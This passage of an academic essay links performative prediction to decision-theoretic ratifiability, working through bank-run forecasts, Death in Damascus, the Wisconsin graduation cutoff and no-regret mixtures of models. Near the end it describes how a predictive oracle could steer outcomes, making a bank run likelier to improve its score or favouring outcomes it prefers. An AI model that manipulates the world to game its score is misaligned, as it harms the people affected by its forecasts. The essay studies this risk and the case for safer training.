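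The outcome depends on the order of moves. If the predictor moves first and the world model replies, q will be f(p) whatever the predictor reports, so the predictor chooses the report with the best score after the reply, which is the performatively optimal one. Economists call this a Stackelberg game. Skyrms cites a 1988 paper by Bernard Walliser that connects maximizing evidential value with Stackelberg games, so decision theorists had also come across this half of the correspondence.

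Treutlein and Hudson suggest that both players could be parts of a single AI system. Suppose developers train an oracle only on historical data. Its predictions can't change those data, so training never rewards it for choosing a prediction because of its effects. The oracle may still learn to match its predictions to its beliefs, and those beliefs may correctly include how people will react to the prediction. It would then have to find a report that still matches its beliefs once they take the report into account. Treutlein and Hudson show only that the equilibria are fixed points, and they note that what actually happens depends on how the trained system reasons.

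They then say that the game could also arise for an agent who uses causal decision theory to maximize her score, if she believes that her report causally affects the score but is connected with the event's probability only "acausally", meaning that it is evidence about the probability without influencing it. They add that the only ratifiable decision for her is a Nash equilibrium of the oracle game. Oesterheld and colleagues repeat this remark in the paper.

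In a variant of Newcomb's problem, a forecaster writes down a probability p of a bank run and seals it in an envelope. A reliable predictor has already foreseen p and arranged the bank's affairs so that a run has probability f(p). Her Brier score determines her pay. If she has decided to write 1, she believes that the probability of a run is 0.8. Nothing she writes can change that, so she would rather write 0.8. But if she has decided to write 0.8, she would rather write 0.7. Only 0.6 is ratifiable. An evidential decision theorist would write 1, because doing so is evidence that her expected loss is 0.20, compared with 0.24 if she writes 0.6.

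Oesterheld and colleagues see the same division in epistemic decision theory, which studies what an agent should believe when her beliefs affect the facts. They cite a 2013 paper by the philosopher Hilary Greaves. One of the causal theories she discusses would select the equilibria of the oracle game, while the evidential theory would select the performatively optimal beliefs.

### When the prediction is a cause

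The most important difference between a stable prediction and a ratifiable choice is that the prediction can influence what it predicts. The newspaper, unlike the forecaster with the envelope, publishes its forecast, and the forecast frightens depositors. Perdomo and colleagues suggest treating the data that a model brings about as the result of an intervention that sets the model's parameters. Skyrms's test, however, assumes that the agent's acts have no causal influence on the states. The formulas match only if one treats the data as a state that the model can't influence, but performative prediction is the study of models that can influence their data.

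Under causal decision theory, agents should take into account their real influence on outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a student who decides not to study because he reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it. His mistake is to treat the result as settled when studying would make him more likely to pass.

An informed causal agent at the newspaper would avoid this mistake. She can influence whether depositors panic, but not how they respond to forecasts, which f describes. If she knows f and cares only about her Brier score, she calculates that publishing p has an expected loss of 0.3 − 0.1p, so she publishes 1. She learns nothing new about f from this decision, so 1 still looks best afterward. For her, 1 is ratifiable and 0.6 is not. Ratifiability would add something to her calculation only if her decision were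 evidence about how depositors respond.

A stable prediction is ratifiable for an agent who treats the effect of her prediction as something she can learn about but not change. An informed agent who takes that effect into account would choose the optimal prediction, whether she was a causal or an evidential decision theorist. A position on Newcomb's problem therefore doesn't determine whether to want a stable predictor or an optimal one, and even a committed two-boxer could consistently want either.

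If the newspaper only wants the lowest loss, myopic retraining repeats the student's mistake. But its readers presumably don't want it to cause bank runs in order to improve its score, and they might prefer a forecaster that treats its influence as fixed. Developers can build this into training with a stop-gradient, an instruction to treat a quantity as a constant so that training doesn't adjust the model to change it.

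### When a stable model is inaccurate

A stable prediction can be inaccurate even for an agent who treats her influence as fixed. The proof that stable predictions are fixed points assumed that the forecaster could report any probability, but real models are more limited. Suppose the bank has two equally large groups of borrowers, but its model can only give everyone the same probability of default, p. The true probability is 0.1 + 0.5p in one group and 0.5 + 0.5p in the other. The average is 0.3 + 0.5p, so under Brier loss the only stable prediction is 0.6. The true probabilities are then 0.4 and 0.8, so the prediction is wrong for every borrower.

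If the bank switches to a model that can tell the groups apart, the old prediction is no longer stable. The only stable pair of predictions is now 0.2 for one group and 1 for the other, and both are correct. The overall default rate is still 0.6, but everyone in the second group now defaults. Ratifiability depends on the available alternatives in the same way, since an option may be ratifiable only because a better one is missing.

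Scoring rules that aren't strictly proper also separate stability from accuracy. When the loss is the distance between the report and the outcome, for instance, the best report is 1 if the event is more likely than not and 0 if it is less likely than not. In the bank-run example, the correct forecast of 0.6 is not stable under this rule, because reporting 1 would reduce the expected loss from 0.48 to 0.40. Instead there are three stable forecasts:

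- If the newspaper announces 1, a run has probability 0.8, so 1 is the best report.
- If it announces 0, a run has probability 0.3, so 0 is the best report.
- If it announces 0.4, a run has probability 0.5. Every report then has the same expected loss, so 0.4 is stable because of the tie.

None of the three is correct. All of them are ratifiable for a forecaster who is paid by this rule and treats the probability of a run as fixed, so ratifiability and stability still agree. If a rule is proper but not strictly proper, a correct forecast is always stable, but incorrect ones may be too. In the extreme case, a rule gives every forecast the same score, so every forecast is stable.

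Engineers also rarely compare a model with every alternative. They usually adjust its parameters in small steps until this no longer reduces the loss on the current data. A large neural network can end up at a local optimum, where very different parameters would do better on the same data. It then passes only a local version of the test. This resembles Bell and colleagues' weak ratifiability, which also leaves some alternatives out of the comparison.

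For a single probability under the Brier loss, small steps are enough. If the event's probability stays fixed at q, the slope of the expected loss at p is 2(p − q), which is zero only at p = q. For smooth proper rules in general, Oesterheld and colleagues show that the slope of the expected score is g′(p)(f(p) − p), where g′(p) measures how heavily the rule penalises small errors near p. If g′(p) is zero somewhere, training can stall there even though the forecast is wrong. For some strictly proper rules, g′(0.8) = 0. Under one such rule, a newspaper that started at 1 and took small enough steps would approach 0.8 and get stuck, while the true probability of a run approached 0.7.

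### Mixtures of models

The correspondence is looser for mixtures of models. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, measure each model's loss on the data it brings about and average the results. They call the mixture stable if no single model would have a lower loss on the combined data.

In the earlier example, a city's residents cut the chance of dry taps from 0.9 to 0.1, but only if the city announces a chance of at least 0.5. If the city tosses a fair coin between announcing 0.49 and 0.5, its average Brier loss is about 0.254. The best single forecast for the combined outcomes is 0.5, with a loss of 0.25, so the mixture is very nearly stable. Yet once the city has announced either forecast, it could name a much better one.

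The mixture can do this well because its rivals have to give the same forecast whichever way the coin lands. In the earlier coordination game, the other player's choice depended only on the agent's probabilities, not on which action she drew, but the city's residents respond to the actual forecast. A stable mixture of models is therefore not always a ratifiable mixture in the decision theorists' sense.

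### Why van Fraassen's difficulty does not arise offline

Van Fraassen's prisoners are a problem for Jeffrey's version of the test because their slips between decision and act are correlated. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, explains why self-knowledge does not solve this problem. A prisoner may know all her beliefs and desires and exactly how she deliberated, but a slip is not a product of those things, so it still gives her evidence about the other prisoner.

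Ellery Eells and Elliott Sober had tried to protect evidential decision theory from such cases. They argued that an agent shouldn't apply a theory of rational choice if she thinks her act will match the state whatever she decides. Armendt replies that slips can be correlated with the state while the act remains far from inevitable, and that the agent then still has a real decision to make. If he is right, the difficulty is serious for Jeffrey's test.

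It does not affect engineers who refit a model offline, on stored data. To find L(B | A), they run model B on records collected while A was in use. They don't have to imagine deploying A and getting B instead, and running B can't change those records. Skyrms notes that a correlation of van Fraassen's kind can survive deliberation if the agent is still uncertain of her act, but the engineers know which model was in use. Offline refitting therefore carries out Skyrms's version of the test, not Jeffrey's.

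This protection depends on evaluating models offline. Suppose the bank tries out model B on a random sample of new applicants. B determines their interest rates and so influences whether they default. The trial measures something close to L(B | B), B's loss on data that B brought about. If the bank keeps whichever model does best in such trials, it is searching for an optimal model rather than a stable one.

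## Problems in which no option is ratifiable

An agent may have no ratifiable option. The standard example is a story that Gibbard and Harper (1978) brought into decision theory in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and then says, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man rides to Aleppo that night, and the next day Death finds him there. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because he knew they were due to meet in Aleppo.

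Gibbard and Harper turn this into a decision problem by supposing that Death works from an appointment book. The man will die if and only if the book names the city he is in. He knows that the book is based on very good predictions of where people would be. His choice of city can't change the entry, but it is strong evidence about it.

Let dying be worth −10 and surviving 0, and suppose that the book is right 90 percent of the time whichever city he chooses.

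| Supposed decision | Chance that Death waits in Damascus | Value of staying in Damascus | Value of going to Aleppo | Ratifiable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay in Damascus | 0.9 | −9 | −1 | No |
| Go to Aleppo | 0.1 | −1 | −9 | No |

If the man has decided to stay in Damascus, he thinks Death is probably there, so Aleppo looks better. If he has decided to go to Aleppo, Damascus looks better.

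Evidential decision theory assigns −9 to both options, so it favors neither. Harper considers a version in which staying would also let the man visit his mother. If the visit is worth 0.5, an evidential decision theorist stays. But staying is still not ratifiable, because once the man has decided to stay, staying is worth −8.5 to him and leaving is worth −1.

A causal decision theorist who ignores the test and uses his current beliefs will go wherever he thinks Death is less likely to be. But as he leans towards that city, he becomes more confident that Death is there, and the theory then recommends the other city.

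### A forecast with no correct value

Farina and Perdomo discuss a forecasting problem with the same structure, which first appeared in the 2020 paper *Performative Prediction*. The outcome is 0 if the prediction is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. A traffic service might face this problem when it announces the probability that a bridge will jam. If it announces more than 1/2, so many drivers take another route that the bridge stays clear. If it announces 1/2 or less, they all take the bridge and it jams.

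No prediction is stable here. If the service announces 1/2 or less, the bridge jams, and 1 would have been a better prediction. If it announces more than 1/2, the bridge is clear, and 0 would have been better. If the service refits its model to the latest data each day, its announcements alternate between 0 and 1 forever, and each is as wrong as possible.

A performatively optimal prediction still exists. Under squared loss it is 1/2, which has a loss of 1/4, even though a jam is certain once the service announces that prediction.

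Real drivers would probably have different thresholds. Some would avoid the bridge at a forecast of 0.3 and others only at 0.8, so traffic would change gradually with the forecast. The reaction function would then be continuous, or close to it, and a continuous function of this kind always has a fixed point. A sudden jump is more likely when an institution applies one cutoff to everybody.

### The Wisconsin cutoff

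Farina and Perdomo's real example is a system that predicted which Wisconsin public school students would graduate on time. The state ran it from 2012 to 2023, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). The system gave each student a score, the estimated probability of graduating on time, and labeled the student high-risk if the score plus a margin, usually about 0.03, was below 0.785. The state's education department advised schools to attend to these students first, in the hope that the warnings would prove false.

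In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) compared students just above and just below the cutoff to test whether the labels helped. These students should differ little except in their labels, so a sudden difference in their graduation rates would probably be due to the label. Using 1,888 students near the boundary between moderate and high risk, they estimated that the high-risk label raised the chance of graduating by 4.8 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from −2 to 11.6 points, so the label may have had no effect.

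Farina and Perdomo describe this result as a discontinuous jump in the likelihood of graduation, which is more than the data support. The cutoff changed which students schools were supposed to help first, but nobody has established that it changed how many graduated. The state did not tell schools what to do about a score, which might explain a weak effect.

Suppose the effect is real and a student has a 0.74 chance of graduating with a moderate-risk label and a 0.79 chance with a high-risk one. If the system gives her a score of 0.74, she gets the high-risk label and her chance becomes 0.79. If it gives her 0.79, she gets the moderate-risk label and her chance becomes 0.74. Neither score is correct, but a score of 0.755 would give her the moderate-risk label and be off by only 0.015. So even if the effect is real, only students close to the cutoff would lack a correct score, and their scores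 need not be far off, which makes this case much less extreme than the bridge.

### Tossing a coin

The standard remedy in decision theory is a mixture. Suppose the man in Damascus can toss a fair coin to choose his city, and Death can foresee that he will toss it but not how it will land. Once he has decided to toss, he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city. Going to Damascus, going to Aleppo and tossing the coin are then each worth −5. No alternative does better than tossing, so the mixture is ratifiable. It also raises his chance of survival from 10 percent to 50 percent.

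Harper defends the coin against the suspicion that it is just a device for rescuing the theory by pointing out that game theory needs mixtures for the same reason. In a zero-sum game, a player whose opponent can anticipate her choice often has to randomise, and nobody thinks this is a defect of game theory. Harper treats Death in Damascus as a zero-sum game between the man and Death.

A ratifiable mixture exists under fairly general conditions. Let x be the probability that the man stays, and suppose that his credence that Death is in Damascus is 0.1 + 0.8x, which agrees with the table when x is 0 or 1. Staying is then better than leaving by 8 − 16x. This advantage changes continuously from 8 when he is sure to leave to −8 when he is sure to stay, so it must be zero somewhere in between, here at x = 1/2. At that point the two cities are equally good, so no other mixture of them is better.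 For more than two options, the proof uses a fixed-point theorem, as does John Nash's proof that every finite game has an equilibrium in mixtures.

The argument works only if the man's beliefs change continuously with x. If he were certain that Death would be in Damascus whenever x was at least 1/2, and in Aleppo otherwise, the advantage would jump from 10 to −10 without ever being zero, and no mixture would be ratifiable. The argument also assumes that a mixture is worth the weighted average of its options.

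A ratifiable mixture can be a very good choice. Harper discusses a problem that Reed Richter published in 1985, in which two people expect to choose alike. If both choose A, each gets 10. If both choose B, each loses 1,000. If they choose differently, each gets 100. Richter thought it obvious that one should choose A, but A isn't ratifiable, because someone who expects her partner to choose A would get 100 by choosing B. The ratifiable mixture chooses A with probability of about 0.924. If both people adopt it and draw independently, each can expect 16.8, which is more than the 10 each would get if both chose A. No other mixture would give them more if both adopted it.

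Evidential decision theory can recommend a poor choice when no option is ratifiable. In *Back to ratificationism?* (2014), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a choice between a black box and a white box. If a reliable predictor foresaw that the agent would open the black box, the predictor put $2 in it and a million dollars in the white one. If the predictor foresaw white, the black box contains $1,000 and the white box $1. Neither box is ratifiable. An evidential decision theorist opens the black box and expects $2, even though, as Schwarz points out, this choice makes her almost certain that the white box contains a million dollars.

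Suppose the predictor knows how likely the agent is to open each box but not which one she will open, and guesses "black" with the same probability as she chooses it. The ratifiable mixture then opens the white box about 99.9 percent of the time and is worth about $999. An even mixture would be worth about $250,000, but it is not ratifiable, because an agent who thinks there is an even chance of a million dollars in the white box would rather open that box for certain. Choosing a ratifiable mixture can therefore cost the agent a lot of money, as taking both boxes does in Newcomb's problem.

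### After the coin has landed

Suppose the man tosses his coin and it comes up Aleppo. The mixture gave him a good reason to toss the coin, but his reason to follow it is weaker, and one can object that he no longer has any. If Death couldn't foresee the toss, the result gives the man no new evidence. Both cities still look equally good, so he has no more reason to follow the coin than to ignore it. If he starts deliberating again, he is back in the original problem, because Death may have foreseen any firm choice he now makes himself.

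Harper's account suggests, as a partial answer, that the man may not need a coin. Whenever he leans towards one city, he finds reasons to prefer the other, so a perfectly rational man would end up leaning equally towards both. If he then had to act, he would act on a whim, which would replace the coin toss. He would not receive an instruction and then have to decide whether to follow it.

The man's problem is worse if Death can foresee how the coin will land. If the toss selects Aleppo, he has good evidence that Death is there, and he would much rather stay where he is. Harper explicitly assumes that Death can't predict the outcome, whether the man tosses a real coin or his own indecision acts as one.

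### States of indecision

Schwarz thinks that an agent in these problems often ought to remain undecided. In the 2014 post, he suggests that indecision can be represented, at least approximately, as a mixture of decisions. He is tempted to say that ideal agents always have such states among their options, in which case they would always have a ratifiable option. But he wonders what would happen if someone punished indecision.

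He took up a version of this worry in *Decision problems without equilibria* (2021). He says there that indecision, like a decision, causes an act, but which act it causes is something like a matter of chance. Suppose that Death can foresee how the man's indecision will resolve. Remaining undecided then means certain death, worth −10. But while he is undecided, the man has no idea which city Death is in, so going firmly to Aleppo instead would give him an even chance of surviving, worth −5. The same is true of Damascus. Both cities look better than indecision, but neither is ratifiable, so the man has no stable option. The existence proof does not apply because this state of indecision is worth less than the average of the options in it.

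J. Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, objected in a comment on the post. He argued that if indecision is a third option, worth −10 wherever Death is, the problem still has an equilibrium, in which the man gives no weight to indecision and equal weight to the two cities. But giving the two cities equal weight seems to be the same as being undecided, so the theory would both require and forbid indecision. Gallow concluded that the theory should not count indecision as an option. Schwarz agreed that indecision is not a further option, but maintained that any theory that recommends it has to take into account how bad indecision is.

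Schwarz doubts that it helps to treat being undecided as just being unsure what one will do, which would leave no process for Death to foresee. Death's sister might kill anyone who finishes deliberating and is still unsure, and it would then seem wise to pick a city. Schwarz also wants decision theory to give instructions for building an ideal agent, which it can't do if it only describes what the agent should believe about her own behaviour.

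In Schwarz's most vivid version, Death always foresees the outcome of indecision but predicts firm decisions correctly only 60 percent of the time. A man who firmly picks a city therefore has a 40 percent chance of surviving, while a man who stays undecided has none. Schwarz considers several responses, including that every choice is irrational and that decision theory gives no guidance in this case, and he isn't sure which is right.

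He is tempted to say that the man should just pick a city. Whichever city the man picks, he will think the other would have been better, but he knows he would have thought the same if he had picked the other. This seems right, at least as a backup rule for problems with no equilibrium. A theory that gives no verdict on a choice between a 40 percent chance of survival and none is not much use to the man. But anyone who accepts the rule has to admit that choosing an unratifiable option is sometimes rational.

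### Finding a single stable model

The traffic service is in much the same position as a man whose coin toss Death can foresee. Drivers respond to the number they hear, not to the odds the service used to choose it. If the service tossed a coin to decide between announcing 0 and announcing 1, its forecast would be completely wrong every day.

Unlike the man, who has to be in one city or the other, the service can limit its loss whatever happens by announcing numbers close to 1/2. Machine-learning researchers have found a general way to hedge like this, using mixtures of models.

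Mixtures can be useful even where a single stable model exists, because finding one can be extremely hard. The difficulty depends on ρ = Lβ/α, where L measures how far the data shift when the model's parameters change, β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and α is a lower limit, across all parameter values, on how sharply the loss curves upward. When ρ is below 1, predictions influence the data only weakly and myopic retraining converges to a stable model.

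Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding even an approximately stable model becomes PPAD-complete in general once ρ exceeds 1. PPAD-complete problems, which include finding a Nash equilibrium, always have a solution, but nobody knows an efficient general method for finding it. The result holds for squared loss and for data that shift linearly with the model's parameters. When the answer must be very precise, the result also holds for ρ only slightly above 1.

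Anagnostides and colleagues also show that, in the worst case, any method that learns about the problem by refitting models to the data that earlier models produced needs exponentially many refits.

These are worst-case results about models with many parameters. Finding a stable forecast of a single probability is easy if the reaction function is continuous. A city could announce 0.5, see whether the true probability was higher or lower, and keep halving the interval that must contain a fixed point. The results don't show that the models companies deploy are hard cases, but they do show that proving a stable model exists may be of little help in finding one.

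### Mixtures from no-regret learning

Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems, that a stable model may not exist and that it may be too hard to find, by using algorithms with low regret. Suppose that engineers deploy a model θₜ in each round t and then observe an example zₜ. After T rounds, their regret is

Regret = Σ ℓ(zₜ; θₜ) − min Σ ℓ(zₜ; θ),

where ℓ is the loss, both sums run over the T rounds, and the minimum is over all single models θ. Regret is therefore how much more the engineers lost than they would have lost with the best single model, used in every round on the same examples. An algorithm has no regret if its average regret per round shrinks to zero, or below, whatever examples it meets.

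In the bridge example, the service loses 1 every day if it refits to the latest day's data, whereas announcing 1/2 every day would have lost only 0.25 a day on the same outcomes. Its regret therefore stays at 0.75 per day.

If the service refits to all the data it has collected, it announces the average of the past outcomes. Starting from 0, its forecasts are 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7 and so on. From the third forecast on, every second one is exactly 1/2, and the ones in between fall towards 1/2. After 100 days, the service has lost about 27.5 in total. It would have lost 25 by announcing 1/2 every day, so its average regret is only about 0.025.

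Farina and Perdomo prove that if engineers run any deterministic no-regret algorithm for T rounds and then deploy one of the T models at random, with equal probabilities, the mixture is stable to within Regret/T. This means that no single model would have an expected loss lower by more than that amount on the data that the mixture brings about. The proof uses the quantity L(B | A), the average loss of model B on the data that result from deploying A:

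1. The algorithm's guarantee holds for any sequence of examples, even one that depends on the models deployed. The deployed models' average loss on the examples is therefore at most Regret/T higher than that of any single rival θ.
2. Each example zₜ is a random draw from the data that θₜ brings about. The expected loss of θₜ on it is therefore L(θₜ | θₜ), and the expected loss of the rival is L(θ | θₜ).
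3. Chance makes the losses on particular examples higher or lower than these values, but the errors have an average of zero. In expectation, then, the average of L(θₜ | θₜ) over the T rounds is at most Regret/T higher than the average of L(θ | θₜ).
4. The first of these averages is the loss of the mixture on its own data, and the second is the loss of the rival on the same data.

The proof assumes nothing about how people respond to predictions, so it holds even if their responses change suddenly. It does need an algorithm with low regret. Farina and Perdomo show that gradient descent qualifies when the loss is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), with Regret/T shrinking in proportion to 1/√T. Large neural networks generally don't have convex losses, so this guarantee doesn't cover them.

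The theorem doesn't contradict the hardness results, because a stable mixture has to meet a weaker standard than a stable model. Game theorists make a similar distinction. Finding a Nash equilibrium is hard, but players who use no-regret algorithms can easily reach a coarse correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each player receives a random recommendation, and none of them would gain by committing beforehand to ignore it. A player may still want to disobey once she has heard the recommendation. Similarly, if the man in Damascus tosses a coin to choose a city and Death can foresee the result, he will want to go to the other city once the coin lands.

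### Stable on average

The bridge forecasts show how weak this standard can be. Suppose the service tosses a fair coin each morning to choose between announcing 0.5 and announcing 0.51. Like the city's coin toss between two forecasts of dry taps, this mixture is nearly stable, because its average loss is about 0.255, compared with 0.25 for the best single forecast. The service could reduce the gap further by replacing 0.51 with 0.501, but every number it announced would still be wrong by at least 1/2.

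Oesterheld and colleagues define regret in a way that would reveal this. They compare the forecaster with a rival who knows each forecast p before making her own, and therefore knows f(p), but doesn't know how the event will turn out. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the rival's best report is f(p). With the Brier loss, the forecaster's expected regret in each round is then (p − f(p))², the squared error of the announced probability. More generally, they prove that if the reaction function is continuous and some further technical conditions hold, average regret goes to zero exactly when the average error of the forecasts does. Treutlein and Hudson note that the forecasts needn't converge, since they could keep moving between fixed points.

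The rival doesn't know the outcome itself. If she did, she would be right every time, and her score would always be the same under a scoring rule that treats the two outcomes alike. The forecaster could then reduce regret only by improving the forecaster's own score, which would reward the forecaster for making events more predictable.

No forecaster can have low regret on the bridge in Oesterheld and colleagues' sense. Any announcement of 1/2 or less is at least 1/2 away from the true probability of 1, and any higher announcement is more than 1/2 away from the true probability of 0. Expected regret is therefore at least 1/4 every day. Randomising doesn't help, because the rival sees which number the service has drawn. Farina and Perdomo's rival has to make the same forecast every day, so it can't use that knowledge.

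Whether stability on average is good enough depends on what someone wants from the forecasts. An engineer has little reason to retrain, because no single model would have done much better on the same data. A city could also use the forecasts to plan how many tow trucks it will need over a year, because their average is close to the share of days with a jam. But a driver deciding whether to take the bridge this morning needs today's forecast to be right, and it is badly wrong. She needs forecasts with low regret in Oesterheld and colleagues' sense.

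The size of the jump also matters. The Wisconsin student's score need not be off by more than a couple of percentage points, which a school could probably tolerate. The bridge forecasts are useless as probabilities, but a driver who kept records would find that the bridge always jams after a forecast of 0.5 and is always clear after 0.51. She could use this pattern as long as few others noticed it, because if most drivers began avoiding the bridge whenever they heard 0.5, it would no longer jam on those days. An honest service would do better to admit that no single probability will be right once announced, or perhaps to give a set of answers, as Heitzig's oracles do.

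## Problems in which several options are ratifiable

The newspaper's bank-run forecast had a single fixed point only because its reaction function was a simplified one. In the original example from Oesterheld and colleagues, announcing p makes the true probability of a run

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last term is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so each of these forecasts is correct once the newspaper announces it. If it announces 0.1, most readers leave their money in the bank and a run is unlikely. If it announces 0.9, enough readers withdraw their money to make a run likely.

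All three forecasts are stable, and all three are ratifiable for a forecaster who treats her influence as fixed. But they differ in their scores and in what retraining does near them:

| Forecast | True probability of a run | Slope of f | Brier loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.225 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.09 |

The slope measures how far the true probability moves when the forecast changes slightly. If the newspaper announces 0.11, the true probability is about 0.104, so refitting brings the forecast closer to 0.1. Each refit also shrinks small errors near 0.9 to about 64 percent of their size. But near 0.6, readers overreact to small changes in the forecast. A forecast of 0.61 makes the true probability about 0.612, so refitting moves the forecast further from 0.6. After 20 refits, a forecast that started at 0.59 would be about 0.13, and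 one that started at 0.61 would be about 0.86.

Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same Brier loss, as did the two extreme answers to Heitzig's startup founder, so the loss gives the forecaster no reason to prefer either. The choice matters to the depositors, because their bank will probably survive under one forecast and probably face a run under the other.

### Self-reinforcing decisions

Gallow's *It Can Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best* describes a choice with the same structure. Amelia must take one of two envelopes, a or b. Yesterday her fairy godfather predicted which one she would take. If he predicted a, he put $1 in a, and if he predicted b, he put $2 in b. He left the other envelope empty. Amelia is certain that he predicted correctly. As in the coordination game, both options are ratifiable, because she expects to find the money in whichever envelope she decides on.

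Philosophers call such a decision self-reinforcing, because choosing either option is evidence that it is the better one. Death in Damascus, by contrast, is self-frustrating. *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* gives an example of a self-reinforcing decision without a predictor. Suppose only the well-being of actual people matters, and someone must choose between two embryos, knowing that the one she chooses will become a person with a life worth living. Whichever she chooses, that person becomes actual and the other never does, so her choice looks right.

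In *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, Hare and Hedden (2015) examine theories on which what a person ought to do can depend on what she believes she will do, a feature they call Decision Dependence. The "ought" is relative to her beliefs. In their example, a hungry party guest ought in this sense to eat a delicious-looking hors d'oeuvre that, unknown to her, contains botulism.

Under causal decision theory, what Amelia should do depends on how confident she is that she will take a. If her credence that she will take a is c, then a is worth c dollars to her and b is worth 2(1 − c). She should take a if c is above 2/3 and b if it is below. If c is 80 percent, for instance, a is worth $0.80 and b only $0.40. This is awkward advice for someone who hasn't made up her mind, because she has to know which way she is leaning before she can use it.

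### Three ways to choose

The most permissive form of ratificationism, which was Jeffrey's original position, allows Amelia to take either envelope. It therefore gives her no help with what looks like an easy choice between $1 and $2. Schwarz complains that ratificationist rules often give no guidance in the cases that prompted philosophers to propose them. His example is a problem with no ratifiable option, but the permissive rule has much the same defect when several options are ratifiable.

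A second possibility is to take the best of the ratifiable options. Spencer (2019), in *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism*, calls a theory of this kind V-ratificationism. If any options are ratifiable, the agent discards the others and ranks the ratifiable ones by how much she would expect to get if she chose each. Amelia takes b, because she would expect $2 from b and $1 from a.

This ranking is the comparison evidential decision theorists make, restricted to options that have passed a causal test. A causal decision theorist may object that if Amelia is already confident that she will take a, then b is probably empty and choosing it won't fill it. In *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, Weirich (1986) defends a rule that also selects the $2. He thinks an agent should first look for options with the best consequences given the circumstances that accompany them. If several qualify, she should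 choose the one whose circumstances and consequences together are best.

Alternatively, Amelia can take the option that her deliberation reaches. Harper's rule has this effect because it ranks the ratifiable options by her current beliefs, which Weirich interprets as her beliefs at the last moment of deliberation. If she starts 80 percent inclined to take a, a looks better, so she leans towards it more strongly and ends up with $1. She ends up with a if her starting inclination towards it is above 2/3 and with b if it is below, just as 0.6 is the dividing line for the newspaper's starting forecasts.

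Weirich objects that beliefs from the last moment of deliberation are out of date by the time the agent decides, because they leave out the evidence the decision provides. He allows that Harper's verdict may be plausible if thinking takes time, but says that someone who could think instantly should take b.

Some philosophers rank ratifiable options by how much better than the alternative each is expected to be, given the decision to take it. Gallow notes that he, David James Barnett and Abelard Podgorski have all defended such a rule for choices between two options. For example, if Amelia decides to take a, she expects a to be better than b by $1. If she decides to take b, she expects b to be better than a by $2. Both options are ratifiable, but the rule requires her to take b because its margin is larger.

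Grading does not always select the best ratifiable option. Suppose the godfather puts $5 in a and $4 in b if he predicts a, but nothing in a and $3 in b if he predicts b. Taking a is worth $5 and taking b is worth $3. But a passes the ratifiability test by only $1 and b passes by $3, so the graded rule requires b. Game theorists call this comparison risk dominance. It favours the option that is safer when the agent is unsure what the other player, here the godfather, has done.

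### Knowing which option is best

Spencer (2023), in *Can It Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best?*, objects that graded ratifiability conflicts with the platitude that it is always permissible to choose an option one knows to be best. Suppose Amelia has resolved to take *a*, always keeps her resolutions, and therefore knows that she will take it. She can infer that *a* contains $1 and *b* contains nothing, yet graded ratifiability still forbids her to take *a*. The same objection applies to the rule of taking the best ratifiable option.

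Gallow accepts that the graded rule violates the platitude, but argues that causal decision theory and Spencer's own theory violate it too. Suppose Casey faces a similar pair of envelopes, with $1 in c if his godmother predicted c and $1,000 in d if she predicted d. He is 99.9 percent sure that he will take c, and Gallow thinks this can be enough for him to know that he will. If so, he also knows that c is the better envelope. But the expected value of c is $0.999 and that of d is $1, so he should take d according to both theories.

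One could reply that Casey doesn't know what he will do, but Gallow points out that a defender of the graded rule could say the same about Amelia. He argues more persuasively that it can be rational to insure a house even if one knows that it won't burn down, because knowledge is compatible with a small chance of error and the loss would be large. If this is right, the platitude is false and can't be used to decide between the rules. That leaves the question of whether Amelia's confidence that she will take a gives her any reason to take it. Harper's rule implies that it does, but this seems a poor reason to settle for $1, since she could have been equally confident about b.

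### The same rules for a predictor

If the newspaper adopts the permissive rule, it may publish 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, and something other than accuracy has to determine which one it publishes. Heitzig worries that a capable oracle might use this freedom to favour outcomes it prefers.

Choosing the best-scoring fixed point removes some of this freedom, but introduces a bias towards predictable outcomes. Suppose the lowest fixed point were 0.2 instead of 0.1. Its Brier loss would be 0.16, so the forecaster would choose 0.9, which has a loss of 0.09. Her forecast would be correct, but she would still be steering, because she would make a run much more likely in order to get a slightly better score.

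Amelia does well by taking the best ratifiable option because her payoffs are in dollars, which she wants. A forecaster following the same rule would choose the ratifiable prediction with the best score, which can be bad for the depositors because the score doesn't measure what they want.

Changing the scoring rule can change which outcome the forecaster steers toward. Suppose the newspaper keeps the Brier loss but also pays her a bonus of 1 whenever a run happens. This rule is still strictly proper, because the bonus wouldn't change which report was best if her forecasts couldn't affect runs. At a fixed point, though, her expected loss after subtracting the bonus is p(1 − p) − p = −p². This is −0.01 at 0.1 and −0.81 at 0.9, so she strongly prefers 0.9. A bonus for avoiding runs would make her prefer 0.1.

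Under any strictly proper rule for a yes-or-no event, the best-scoring fixed point is either the highest or the lowest, because the expected score of a correct forecast is a convex function of the forecast probability p, so no fixed point in the middle can beat both ends. Oesterheld and colleagues note that this problem remains even under rules they designed to make the best-scoring report almost exactly correct. An honest forecaster may therefore still have a strong incentive to push the event's probability towards one extreme.

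Retraining corresponds to taking the option that deliberation reaches. Oesterheld and colleagues favour such procedures, which hold the event's probability fixed while the model adjusts its report. Which fixed point the model reaches depends on accidents such as its initial settings. They suggest that such a model could be safer because its forecasts are honest and it does not select among fixed points to serve any goal.

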